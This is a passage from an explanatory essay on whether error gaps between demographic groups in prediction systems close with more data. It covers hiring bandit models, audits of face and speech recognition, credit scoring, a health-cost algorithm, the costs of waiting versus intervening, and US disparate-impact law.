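They proved that when every round has one candidate from each group, expected regret grows roughly in proportion to √N, where N is the number of firms. With a hundred times as many firms, the total loss is only about ten times as large, so the average loss per firm approaches zero as N grows. Candidates vary enough that the minority candidate is sometimes the obvious choice, and each such hire improves the estimate.

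The result changes when the majority is larger. Suppose there are N firms, candidates have a single characteristic, and each round has one minority candidate and more than log₂N majority candidates. The probability of perpetual underestimation then shrinks no faster than a power of log N. Expected regret is at least that probability times (N − N₀)/K, where N₀ is the number of firms in the sampling phase and K is the number of candidates per round, so apart from logarithmic factors it grows in proportion to the number of firms. The imbalance needn't be extreme, since log₂N is about 10 for 1,000 firms and 20 for a million. In simulations with 1,000 firms and two minority candidates per round, perpetual underestimation was rare with two majority candidates and became more frequent with 10, 30 and 100.

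These results depend on the firms using separate models for the two groups. If the firms pooled the data, every majority hire would also improve predictions for the minority, and the trap would disappear because the groups are identical in this model. Komiyama and Noda keep the models separate because in reality the same reference letter or exam grade can mean different things in different groups. The trap should be weaker where such information means much the same thing in both groups, as Rolf and colleagues' results for income suggest it does.

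The outcome also depends on what employers can observe. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which early discrimination corrects itself if employers learn from good news, such as a worker's breakthrough. If they learn from bad news, such as a serious mistake, two workers who start out almost equal can have very different careers. A favoured worker who avoids mistakes keeps gaining trust, so the employer has no reason to try the other worker. Lending resembles the second case because the most informative event is a default.

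### A subsidy and an interview rule that end

Komiyama and Noda's first remedy is to pay firms to hire people they know little about. The payment is based on the *upper confidence bound*, the highest skill that a candidate could plausibly have given the data so far. Suppose a minority candidate has a predicted skill of 2 and an upper bound of 4.5, while the best majority candidate has a predicted skill of 4 and an upper bound of 4.2. The government pays the firm the difference between the bound and the prediction for whomever it hires, which is 2.5 for the minority candidate and 0.2 for the majority candidate. The firm then does better by hiring the minority candidate, and all later firms learn from the result.

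Under this subsidy, regret grows roughly as √N even when the majority is much larger. The total cost of the subsidy grows at about the same rate, because some uncertainty always remains, so the payments never quite stop. A hybrid version pays only while the uncertainty about a candidate is above a threshold. Regret still grows roughly as √N, but the total subsidy grows no faster than a power of log N. Once firms have a roughly correct estimate for the minority, ordinary variation among candidates leads to enough minority hires to keep improving that estimate. In the simulations, the hybrid had lower regret than the permanent subsidy and cost much less.

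The second remedy is the Rooney Rule, which began in the National Football League and requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate for each job. In this version of the model, a firm chooses two finalists, learns more about each in an interview, and hires one. Without the rule, both finalists may come from the majority every time, and the trap remains. The rule gives an underestimated candidate a chance to do so well in the interview that the firm hires her. The guarantee becomes very weak if interviews are uninformative.

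The Rooney Rule also causes a loss that doesn't shrink with data. With ten majority and two minority candidates of identical average ability, the two strongest both come from the majority 68% of the time. In those rounds the rule replaces the second-strongest candidate with a weaker one, even if firms know everyone's expected skill exactly. Regret therefore grows in proportion to N under a permanent Rooney Rule, as it does when nothing is done. In the simulations, the permanent rule led to more regret than doing nothing. A version that ended after 100 of the 1,000 rounds had lower regret and fairer hiring.

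Komiyama and Noda conclude that affirmative action works best as a temporary measure. It is most valuable at the start, when one more minority hire changes firms' estimates a lot, and it should end when firms would learn little from further hires. This is nearly the opposite of waiting for data before intervening. But their proofs assume that the groups have identical abilities, so fairness and efficiency never conflict in the long run. If abilities differed, an exploration subsidy could still help firms learn how large the difference was, but it would not by itself lead to equal hiring.

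### An exploring model on real job applications

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a similar idea on 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. The company interviewed about 5% of applicants and hired about 10% of those it interviewed. It could learn whether someone met its standards only by interviewing them.

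They trained a logistic regression on 2,617 people whom the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017, to predict whether an interviewee would be hired. They then compared two ways of using it on 39,947 later applicants. The ordinary version chose those with the highest predicted probability. The exploring version ranked people by

predicted probability + 1.96 × exploration bonus,

where the bonus was larger for applicants whose characteristics were unusual in the training data. After every 100 applicants, each version added the outcomes of those it had chosen. Each selected as many people as the company's recruiters did.

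| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of the applicants. The ordinary model received new data for 16 months but still selected them at less than half the recruiters' rate. This is good evidence that waiting for data can fail when the model influences which data arrive. The exploring model selected far more of them, although it was not designed to increase diversity. A version of it without access to race, ethnicity or gender also selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

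The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because the company never used either one. If a model chose someone the recruiters had rejected, Li and colleagues inferred the outcome from similar applicants who did get an interview. This would overstate the models' success if the recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data don't show. But the recruiters worked almost entirely from the same data. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those chosen by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters were not screening out hidden weaknesses.

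The same limitation slowed the exploring model's learning. If it chose 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed only five of them, it learned from only those five. It therefore stayed uncertain about theatre graduates longer and kept choosing them. A model in live use would have learned faster and its bonuses would have shrunk sooner, so the 24.3% figure may be higher than a company would see over the same period.

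The exploring model's hiring rate was about 5 points lower than the ordinary model's, which is one estimate of how much performance is lost by exploring. The study doesn't show that what the model learned made up for this loss within 16 months. In theory the exploring model should eventually do at least as well, and when Li and colleagues simulated changes in applicants' quality in an extension, it learned about them more effectively. They also point out that the gain in diversity will fade if it comes only from the bonuses and the newly chosen applicants turn out to be weaker.

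### When lower standards confirm low expectations

The case for a temporary measure weakens if people change their behaviour in response to it. In Komiyama and Noda's model, each candidate's skill is fixed. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) let workers decide whether to acquire the skill. They found that affirmative action can then either remove a stereotype or entrench it.

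The model's simplest version has a test that workers can pass, fail or get an unclear result on. In a numerical example that fits it, 40% of qualified workers pass and 60% get an unclear result, while 80% of unqualified workers fail and 20% get an unclear result. A good job is worth 1 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An employer loses two and a half times as much by giving the job to an unqualified worker as it gains by giving it to a qualified one.

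Suppose employers trust workers in group W enough to give the job to those with unclear results. Training then raises a W worker's chance of the job from 20% to 100%, so the 80% of workers whose training costs less than 0.8 get trained. If employers trust group B less and require a clear pass, training raises a B worker's chance only from zero to 40%, so 40% get trained. The employers' low opinion of B is then correct, and more data would only confirm it, even though the two groups began with identical abilities and costs.

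Now the government requires employers to give good jobs to both groups at the same rate, which is 84% for W. If B is a small minority, the cheapest way to comply is to leave W's standard alone and give good jobs to most B workers who fail the test. This weakens B workers' reason to train. In the outcome that Coate and Loury show to be stable, employers give good jobs to three quarters of the B workers who fail. Training then raises a B worker's chance of a good job only from 80% to 100%, and the share who train falls from 40% to 20%, which worsens the stereotype even though job assignments are now equal. If the government withdraws the policy, employers go back to requiring a clear pass from B.

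Coate and Loury call this a *patronizing* equilibrium. They also proved that affirmative action always removes the stereotype if lowering the standard always increases the number of people who get the job, even after training changes in response. As a rough guide, this condition holds when the test is a weak indicator of who is qualified, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the standard that most encourages it. They suggest that rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable than making employers promote them, because it strengthens the incentive to train.

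The two models support different interventions. The Rooney Rule changes who gets an interview but not the hiring standard, so it gives people little reason to train less. Employers can meet a requirement for equal hiring rates by lowering the standard. Without intervention, workers who expect rejection have little reason to acquire skills, and Komiyama and Noda note that this would make perpetual underestimation more harmful.

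Some experimental evidence favours temporary support. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) created discrimination in a simple laboratory labour market and then subsidized firms for hiring disadvantaged workers. The subsidies almost eliminated the discrimination, and their size and duration made little difference. But Komiyama and Noda, citing a later version of the study, report that the gains were short-lived if the policy ended before people's beliefs had changed. A fixed end date is therefore riskier than the hybrid subsidy's rule, which ends the policy once the data meet a set standard.

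### Losing accuracy and buying information

Whether early intervention is wasteful depends partly on whether it changes what data the developer will have later. If the lender levels down by refusing more creditworthy people in group A, it loses accuracy and the records those people would have supplied. A hospital usually learns whether a patient died, whatever its model predicted, so it gains no new data by making some predictions less accurate for the sake of equality. Chen and colleagues' objection to trading accuracy for fairness is strongest in cases like these.

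Lowering the threshold for group B, by contrast, added two errors on balance in the earlier example but also gave the lender outcomes for 20 people it would otherwise have refused. With 20 outcomes, the lender can estimate a repayment rate only to within about 11 percentage points. After 20 such rounds, it would have 400 outcomes and could estimate the rate to within about 2.5 points.

If the rate turned out to be 55%, the old threshold had been refusing people whom an accurate model would approve, and the lender could learn this only by lending to them. If the rate turned out to be 45%, the lender would learn little from further approvals and could justify their cost only on grounds of fairness.

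Buying the outcomes is worthwhile only if they are recorded accurately. If staff still mislabel a fifth of group B's repayers, a true repayment rate of 55% will appear as 44%, and the lender will pay for 400 outcomes that confirm the wrong decision. Li and colleagues' exploring model has the same weakness, because it measures quality by whether the company's managers chose to hire someone. If those managers underrate Black applicants in interviews, more interviews will train the model to underrate them too.

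## Evidence from deployed systems

Companies that sell prediction systems seldom publish how much data they used for training or how the systems' errors changed between versions. Most of what outsiders know about error gaps in these products comes from researchers who ran their own test cases through a system and counted the mistakes. Repeating the test after an update shows whether a gap shrank, but the cause is harder to identify because companies usually change several things at once.

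### Two audits of face analysis

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female: Microsoft's, IBM's and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. Existing test sets were of little use for measuring accuracy on darker-skinned women, who made up 4.4% of the people in one US government benchmark, while lighter-skinned men made up 59.4%. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist classified their skin on a six-point scale. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of this set.

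They ran the test in April and May 2017. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated it on the same portraits in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The table shows the share of each group that the programs mislabelled, and the gap in percentage points.

| | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
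|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 34.4 | 16.7 |

The error gap between groups fell by 93% at Microsoft, 89% at Megvii and 51% at IBM, all more than the 40% fall in the 2018 income experiment. The gaps narrowed without raising the error rate for lighter-skinned men, and each program's overall error rate fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points.

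One reason for such large falls is that clear portraits, unlike income surveys, contain very little noise. Microsoft's new version misclassified only 0.5% of the people in the test, so the gap that would remain with unlimited data must be small for these pictures. Ding and colleagues found that fairness measures on their census tasks were more stable from year to year than accuracy, so time did not close those gaps.

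The differences in the table are more reliable than the ratios. IBM's program mislabelled about 94 of 271 darker-skinned women in 2017 and 46 in 2018, but only one of 385 lighter-skinned men each time. The ratio of the two error rates fell from about 130 to 65, and one more mislabelled man would have halved either ratio.

Poor photographs do not explain the original gap. The Nordic portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. The programs still mislabelled between 24% and 36% of the darker-skinned women. Skin colour may not be the whole cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest it may correlate with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

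### What IBM's tenfold improvement measured

IBM announced a much bigger improvement than the second audit found. According to Quartz, the company tested its new program on a similar set of images and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, "a nearly tenfold increase in accuracy". In the second audit, Raji and Buolamwini found an error rate of 17.0%, about half the original rate.

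The main difference is that IBM counted only predictions made with at least 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every prediction. The original program was least confident about darker-skinned women, so such a filter probably removes more of them than of any other group. Abstentions on COMPAS lowered error rates in the same way. Customers who discard uncertain labels might see a figure close to IBM's, but those who use every label should expect the auditors' figure.

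IBM and Microsoft each gave more than one reason for the improvements. In MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, said that the new model had half a million images "with balanced types" and a different neural network. Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training and test data, begun new data collection focused on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. By its own measurements, error rates fell by a factor of up to 20 for people with darker skin and by a factor of nine for women.

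Rolf and colleagues cite the second audit as evidence that targeted data collection can reduce disparities. This is plausible, since both companies emphasised data, but the audit could not test it. To separate the effect of the new images from that of the new network, IBM would have had to train its old network on the new images and its new network on the old ones. If the new images had cut the old network's error for darker-skinned women from, say, 35% to 20%, data would account for most of the improvement. If the error had fallen only to 33%, the new images would have been useful mainly in combination with the new network. No company has published such a comparison.

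In the audits, women's error rates fell by between 10 and 19 points without a comparable rise in men's. The programs must have become better at telling the two apart, because just moving each program's threshold between "male" and "female" would have reduced mistakes about women by increasing mistakes about men.

### Whether public pressure closed the gap

Raji and Buolamwini attribute the improvements partly to publicity. The researchers sent their results to the three companies on 19 December 2017 and named them publicly the following February. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the results, and Microsoft and Megvii released theirs after about 190 days. But Puri said that IBM's model "isn't specifically a response" to the paper, though IBM did use the researchers' benchmark as a guide. He also said in February that IBM had been working on the model for eight or nine months.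 Publicity may therefore have affected IBM's timing and priorities, but the work began well before the company received the results.

The second audit included two companies that the first had not named. In August 2018, Amazon's program mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the program from Kairos, a smaller company, mislabelled 22.5%. Neither made any mistakes about lighter-skinned men. These error rates are limited evidence that publicity led the named companies to improve, because nobody had tested the Amazon and Kairos programs in 2017. Either could have improved just as much from a worse starting point.

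Amazon's result is better evidence on whether gaps close with waiting. Despite its resources, Amazon was still selling a program with a 31-point gap two months after Microsoft had almost closed its own. The general growth of image data had not removed Amazon's gap by itself, whereas companies that worked on the problem directly made rapid progress. These results support the 2018 paper's argument for improving data rather than giving up accuracy, but they do not support simply waiting for more data.

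The improvement may also be narrower than the table suggests. The auditors had not released their portraits, but the published description was detailed enough for a company to build a similar set and tune its program to official photographs. Performance on badly lit or tilted faces could have improved less. No one can extend IBM's series, because the company withdrew from the market in 2020.

### Official tests of face recognition

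The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. This is a different task from telling men from women. A false positive occurs when an algorithm matches photographs of two different people, and a false negative occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

NIST (2019) studied 189 face recognition algorithms and found that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by factors of less than 3. In one-to-one comparisons, such as unlocking a phone, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces.

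The differences look much smaller in percentage points. The Security Industry Association, a trade body whose members sell such systems, reports in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that only four of 116 algorithms tested on American police photographs had a false positive rate above 1% for any group defined by sex or race. One algorithm wrongly matched Black men once in 4,000 comparisons (0.025%).

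An invented example, with rates in the range that NIST reported, shows how the two measures can rank the same gaps in opposite orders.

| | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.01% | 0.5% | 50 | 0.49 points |
| False negative rate | 1% | 2.5% | 2.5 | 1.5 points |

The gap between groups is far larger for false positives when measured as a ratio, but larger for false negatives when measured as a difference. How the system is used matters more than either measure. A traveller who is not recognised by a passport gate can usually go to a desk, so a 1.5-point difference in false negatives is mostly an inconvenience. A police search may compare one photograph with a million others. At the same threshold, a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce about 100 wrong matches, and a rate of 0.5% would produce about 5,000. Police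 systems normally use stricter thresholds or show only the best few candidates, but the trade body's argument from small percentages is still less reassuring for searches than for phones.

Some of NIST's results suggest that training data matter. Algorithms developed in Asia did not show the same dramatic difference in false positives between Asian and white faces, and NIST named the training data as a possible reason. It did not test that explanation, and the developers may have differed in other ways. Building a system in Asia also does not guarantee a smaller gap for other groups. In 2017, Face++ mislabelled more than a third of darker-skinned women.

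The 2019 study also found that the algorithms with the most equal results in one-to-many searches were among the most accurate. A developer could therefore improve accuracy and equality together, at least within the range of products then on sale. But this compares different companies, and the better ones probably had more data, computing power and skilled engineers.

NIST still tests new algorithms for these differences. *FRTE Demographics* includes a table, last updated in March 2025, that summarizes how both error rates vary with age, sex and race. Buyers can use the table to choose a product with a smaller gap, whatever its cause. It is less useful for deciding whether to wait for more data, because NIST tests finished algorithms and does not vary their training sets.

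### Speech recognition

The best-known study of error gaps in speech recognition, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), found a gap between Black and white speakers in systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. It used recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

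The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft had the lowest rates, 27% and 15%, and Apple the highest, 45% and 23%. The gap was much smaller for Microsoft (12 percentage points) than for Apple (22), but the ratio between the groups' rates was similar, at 1.8 and 2.0. If the other companies had matched Microsoft's rates, the error rate would still have been nearly twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers.

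Average error rates don't show how often a transcript is useless. The systems got at least half the words wrong in 23% of recordings of Black speakers and 1.6% of recordings of white speakers.

Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the part of the system responsible for the racial gap. Speech recognisers of that period had an acoustic model, which links sounds to possible words, and a language model, which estimates which words are likely to follow one another. The gap was just as large on phrases that Black and white speakers had both used word for word. Differences in grammar or vocabulary could not have caused the gap on these phrases, so the researchers traced it to the acoustic models and suggested that the companies had trained them on too little speech from Black Americans.

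If the researchers are right that the gap comes mainly from a shortage of recordings, the kind of data matters more than the amount. Adding billions of words of text would improve a company's language model but would not address the main source of the gap. However, the companies did not disclose their training data, so the shortage is only inferred. The Black and white speakers also came from different parts of the country, and some of the gap may reflect regional accents. Differences in microphones or background noise could also contribute, although the researchers matched the samples for speakers' age and sex and the length of the recordings.

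The study measured the gap at one point in time, so it cannot show whether more data has reduced it since. Its figures also do not describe current products. Many newer recognisers use a single network for both parts of the task and train on far more audio. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of recordings. Comparing Whisper with the 2020 systems could not separate the effect of more speech from that of a new design, just as the IBM comparison could not separate the effect of new images from that of a new network.

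### Thin credit files

American credit bureaus hold records on more than 200 million people, but some of those records contain very little. A person who has had few loans or cards, or has had them only briefly, has a *thin* credit file. These thin files seem a more likely reason for unequal errors in credit scoring than a shortage of records.

Blattner and Nelson (2021) found in *How Costly is Noise?* that widely used credit scores predicted default between 5 and 10% less accurately for minority and low-income borrowers than for others. Fallah and colleagues cite this result as one reason why a model that predicts well for one group can predict poorly for another.

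Blattner and Nelson then asked whether the scoring model or the data caused the gap. One possible fault in the model was that lenders are not allowed to use race, so a single formula has to fit groups for whom the same information can mean different things. They found that such problems explained little of the gap. Most of it arose because the credit files contained less information about future default for the disadvantaged groups. In the terms of Chen and colleagues' theorem, the cause was mainly noise, not model bias.

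Suppose half of a mortgage lender's applicants in group B have a 95% chance of repaying and the other half have a 65% chance. The lender needs at least an 85% chance of repayment to make a profit. With full credit files, it can tell the two halves apart and approve the first. With empty files, everyone in the group appears to have an 80% chance, so the lender refuses them all. A million more empty files would only make it more certain of the 80% estimate. Rent payment records that separated the two halves would let it approve half of the group, all of whom meet its 85% threshold.

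Blattner and Nelson used an economic model of the US mortgage market to estimate the effect of better information. When they simulated lending with equally precise credit scores for all groups, the disparities in approval rates and in *credit misallocation* fell by about half. Credit misallocation means refusing people who would have repaid or lending to people who would not. Much of the gain for minority applicants came from approving people whom lenders had wrongly refused.

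This result supports the 2018 paper's advice to add columns when groups differ in noise, but about half of the disparity in approvals would remain even if the scores were equally precise across groups. The simulation does not show which new facts would make them so, or how much collecting those facts would cost. It also tests no change that a lender has actually made, so it is less direct evidence than the repeated face audits, although it better isolates the role of information.

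Waiting does little to fill out these thin files, because people build a credit history mainly by borrowing. Someone refused credit because of a thin file may still have one five years later. One lender's refusal therefore also leaves every later lender who consults the bureau with less information.

### The health-cost algorithm

In health care, a large, detailed data source can still produce the wrong ranking of patients. Many American hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as specially trained nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm that helps select these patients. They had records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

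The algorithm predicted medical costs for the coming year about equally well for Black and white patients. Patients from either group with the same score went on to have about the same costs, so an auditor who checked the predictions against recorded costs would have found little wrong.

But the hospital wanted to help the sickest patients, and spending understated how sick Black patients were relative to white patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, largely because they had less access to care and received less of it. At the score where the hospital began automatically considering patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

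This is label bias, and adding more records of the same kind does not correct it. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients, roughly 75 times as many as the hospital had, and found the same pattern.

The researchers then trained two models on the same patients and input variables, one to predict total costs and the other to predict the number of active chronic conditions.

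| Target that the model predicted | Black patients' share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total medical costs | 14.1% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The highest-risk group was the top 3% of patients by predicted risk. The two models differed only in what they predicted, so the change in target must have caused the increase. None of the face audits supports a conclusion nearly as firm. Chronic conditions are an imperfect measure too, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. A group with less access to care may therefore be sicker than even the second model predicts.

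The researchers separately estimated how far the original algorithm was from treating equally sick patients alike. They started with the patients it had selected automatically, 17.7% of whom were Black, and replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. That figure is much higher than the 26.7% from retraining because it is a simulated ideal based on the patients' known conditions.

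The manufacturer also tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. Under the original algorithm, Black patients in the company's national data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new target cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The change required no data from additional patients, and the company could have made it as soon as someone compared the scores with a direct measure of health.

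## Deciding whether to wait or act, and what the law asks

The maker of the health-cost algorithm had no reason to wait for more data. The choice is harder for a lender whose error gap shrinks as records accumulate. It has to decide on people's loans in the meantime, so waiting does harm, which the lender can estimate.

### What nine months of waiting costs

In the earlier example, both groups have the same error floor and the gap is 4.22/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Suppose the lender starts with 1,000 examples and receives 1,000 new cases each month, 100 from the minority and 900 from the majority. It decides each case with its current model, learns the true outcome and retrains at the end of the month. After nine months it has 10,000 examples, and the gap has fallen from 13.3 points to 4.2.

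Over those nine months, the model makes about 63 more errors about minority applicants than it would if their error rate matched the majority's.

| Month | Training examples at the start | Gap, in points | Extra minority errors so far | Break-even rise in the majority's error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 13.3 | 13 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 9.4 | 23 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 7.7 | 30 | 0.9 |
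| 6 | 6,000 | 5.4 | 49 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 9,000 | 4.4 | 63 | 0.5 |

The last column gives the rise in the majority's error rate that would add as many errors as the gap causes in that month. This rise is a ninth of the gap because there are nine majority applicants for every minority applicant. Over the whole period, an intervention that removed all 63 extra errors would leave the total number of errors unchanged if it raised the majority's error rate by about 0.8 points, or about 63 of the 8,100 majority applicants.

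Suppose the intervention raises the majority's error rate by exactly one percentage point. Keeping it for nine months removes 63 errors and adds 81, which is worse than waiting, but keeping it for only two months removes 23 and adds 18, which is better. Nearly half the harm from waiting comes in the first three months, when data are scarcest and the 2018 advice against intervening is meant to apply.

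The calculation overstates the intervention's benefit by assuming that it removes the whole gap. With only 100 minority records, the model lacks information that moving a threshold can't supply. An intervention that removed half the extra errors would break even at about 0.4 points.

### What moves the break-even point

Loans take years to repay, so outcomes can arrive much more slowly than applications. If the lender decides 1,000 cases a month but learns only 100 outcomes a month, it has 1,900 examples after nine months and an error gap of 9.7 points. By then minority applicants have suffered 103 extra errors, and the break-even point is 1.3 points instead of 0.8. An intervention that lowers the majority's accuracy by one point is worth keeping for twelve months instead of two. Reaching 10,000 examples would take seven and a half years, and minority applicants would suffer about 580 extra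 errors in that time.

A small lender that has 100 applicants a month and learns every outcome would also need seven and a half years, but it would make only about 58 extra errors in that time because it makes far fewer decisions. The number of decisions per recorded outcome therefore matters more than the number of months.

Errors also differ in severity. Suppose a hospital's model misses a disease more often in the minority, and the intervention would send more healthy people in the majority for a follow-up test. If one missed case is as bad as ten unnecessary tests, the break-even point rises from 0.8 points to nearly 8. If the intervention instead caused missed cases to prevent unnecessary tests, the break-even point would fall to less than 0.1.

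The conclusion reverses if the lender closes the gap by levelling down, which means raising the majority's error rate to match the minority's. This adds about 565 errors over the nine months and removes none, so waiting always results in fewer errors.

Waiting is worse if some of the gap would remain however much data the lender collected. If the minority's error floor is five points higher than the majority's, the minority suffers 108 extra errors over the nine months instead of 63, and at least five extra errors every month after that, however long the lender waits.

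### Delaying, reviewing and collecting first

The lender could also wait to use the model until it has more data. Whether that protects the minority depends on who or what makes the decisions in the meantime. Suppose loan officers are wrong about 10% of applicants in each group, and the model's error floors are zero. In its first month the model would be wrong about 20% of minority applicants and 7% of majority applicants, and it would not match the officers on minority applicants until the fourth month. Delaying for four months would prevent about 16 errors on minority applicants but add about 193 on majority applicants. If the officers were instead wrong about 20% of minority applicants, the delay would prevent no errors on that group.

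While it waits, the lender can run the model in the background and compare its predictions with how the loans turn out. This produces a test set without exposing anyone to the model's mistakes, although the lender still learns outcomes only for people the officers approve.

Human review of selected cases is a smaller step. Suppose officers can review the 100 applications with the least certain predictions each month. If the model would be wrong about 40 of them and the officers are wrong about 25, the review prevents 15 errors a month. That is more than the 13 extra errors the minority suffers in the first month, but nearly all the people it helps may belong to the majority, so the lender has to check which group they belong to.

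Human review is also easy to recommend without saying how it would work. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, asked 37 graduate students to propose remedies for unfair systems. Students often suggested human oversight without considering the consequences of giving people the final decision. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed more comprehensive data collection, which the researchers considered correct but too vague to act on. Advice to wait for more data is also too vague unless it specifies which data, from whom and by when. Reviewers can also rely too much on automated systems or distrust them, and Leslie and colleagues list both as sources of bias.

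Collecting data before intervening looks best where the lender can do it quickly. If it obtained 800 extra minority records at the start, the minority would suffer about 43 fewer errors over the nine months, or one fewer for roughly every 18 records, and the majority would lose nothing. The lender also wouldn't need a reliable estimate of the gap, which a correction requires. However, collecting 800 records from its own minority applicants would take eight months at the current rate. The lender would have to get them from another source, whose applicants may differ from its own.

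### When a temporary measure should end

Waiting does the most harm at the start, so a temporary measure can do better than either a permanent one or none, as the hiring models also suggested. The difficulty is choosing when to end it. In the example, an intervention that lowers the majority's accuracy by one point should end when the gap falls below nine points, at about 2,200 examples.

The lender can't observe that moment directly. A test on 100 minority applicants that finds an error rate of 14% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. But the lender knows exactly how many records it has, so it could set the measure to expire at 220 minority examples and test the gap again then. If the gap is still much larger than the curve predicted, the curve was wrong and the lender has a reason to keep the measure.

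A calendar date is a worse trigger for ending the measure, because data can arrive more slowly than planned. If only 100 outcomes arrive each month, a measure set to end after two months would need to run for twelve.

### Who bears the errors in the meantime

The break-even calculation counts errors of the same severity equally, whoever suffers them. But waiting concentrates errors on minority applicants, whose risk of a wrong decision over the nine months is on average seven points higher than that of majority applicants. An intervention at the break-even point spreads the same number of errors over nine times as many people, raising each person's risk by 0.8 points. Someone who gives priority to the people already at greatest risk would accept an increase of more than 0.8 points. Chen and colleagues, who object to knowingly making worse predictions about patients, might accept only a smaller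 increase.

A better model later does not fully make up for early errors against the minority, because the benefit goes to other people. An applicant whom the lender wrongly refuses in the first month gets nothing from the model it uses in the tenth. The lender can repair some of this harm by inviting early applicants to reapply, but a hospital can't do the same for a patient whose disease has spread.

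An applicant also can't tell a temporary effect of a small sample from prejudice. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that hiring tools built on data that don't reflect all workers can shut out qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. Burrows chaired the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal law against job discrimination. By her argument, if an employer can't show that a tool measures what the job requires, rejected applicants have little reason to accept the result while the employer gathers data.

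### Data collection as surveillance

Collecting more data can burden the group it is meant to help. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, criticised a proposal by Dutta and colleagues to collect more facts about members of the disadvantaged group only. In theory, this would improve predictions for that group and leave them unchanged for everyone else. Cooper objected that collecting data is often a form of surveillance, and that American authorities already watch some of these groups more closely than others. The proposal would require people in the disadvantaged group to give up more privacy to get predictions as accurate as everyone else's.

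Cooper thought extra collection of this kind would almost certainly be unfair for mortgages but might be more tolerable in health care. That seems too strong for mortgages. Lenders turn down people with thin credit files because they know too little about them, and many of these applicants might gladly share their rent payments. But consent is less free when the alternative is being refused a loan. If reliable tenants volunteer their records, the lender may start to treat not sharing as a bad sign, and then everyone has to share. Asking all applicants for the same facts would remove the unequal burden, but it would mean collecting more data overall.

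The objection applies most directly to Chen and colleagues' advice to add facts about each person, and less to records that accumulate through ordinary business. The objection also applies to fairness interventions, since a lender that doesn't know who belongs to which group can't measure or correct a gap between groups. Cooper suggested deciding beforehand how much surveillance is acceptable, then looking for a few highly informative facts within that limit.

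### Small numbers in American hiring law

Discrimination law mostly concerns *indirect discrimination*, which Leslie and colleagues describe as a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. Americans call it *disparate impact*, and a federal law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, prohibits it in employment. If a selection method has a disparate impact, the employer must prove that the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

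Since 1978 the main guide to applying this law has been the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In the text published by the EEOC (2024), agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. More data does not necessarily bring selection rates closer together. In the lender's original table the ratio between the groups' rates is 0.59, and a perfect classifier would lower it to 0.5.

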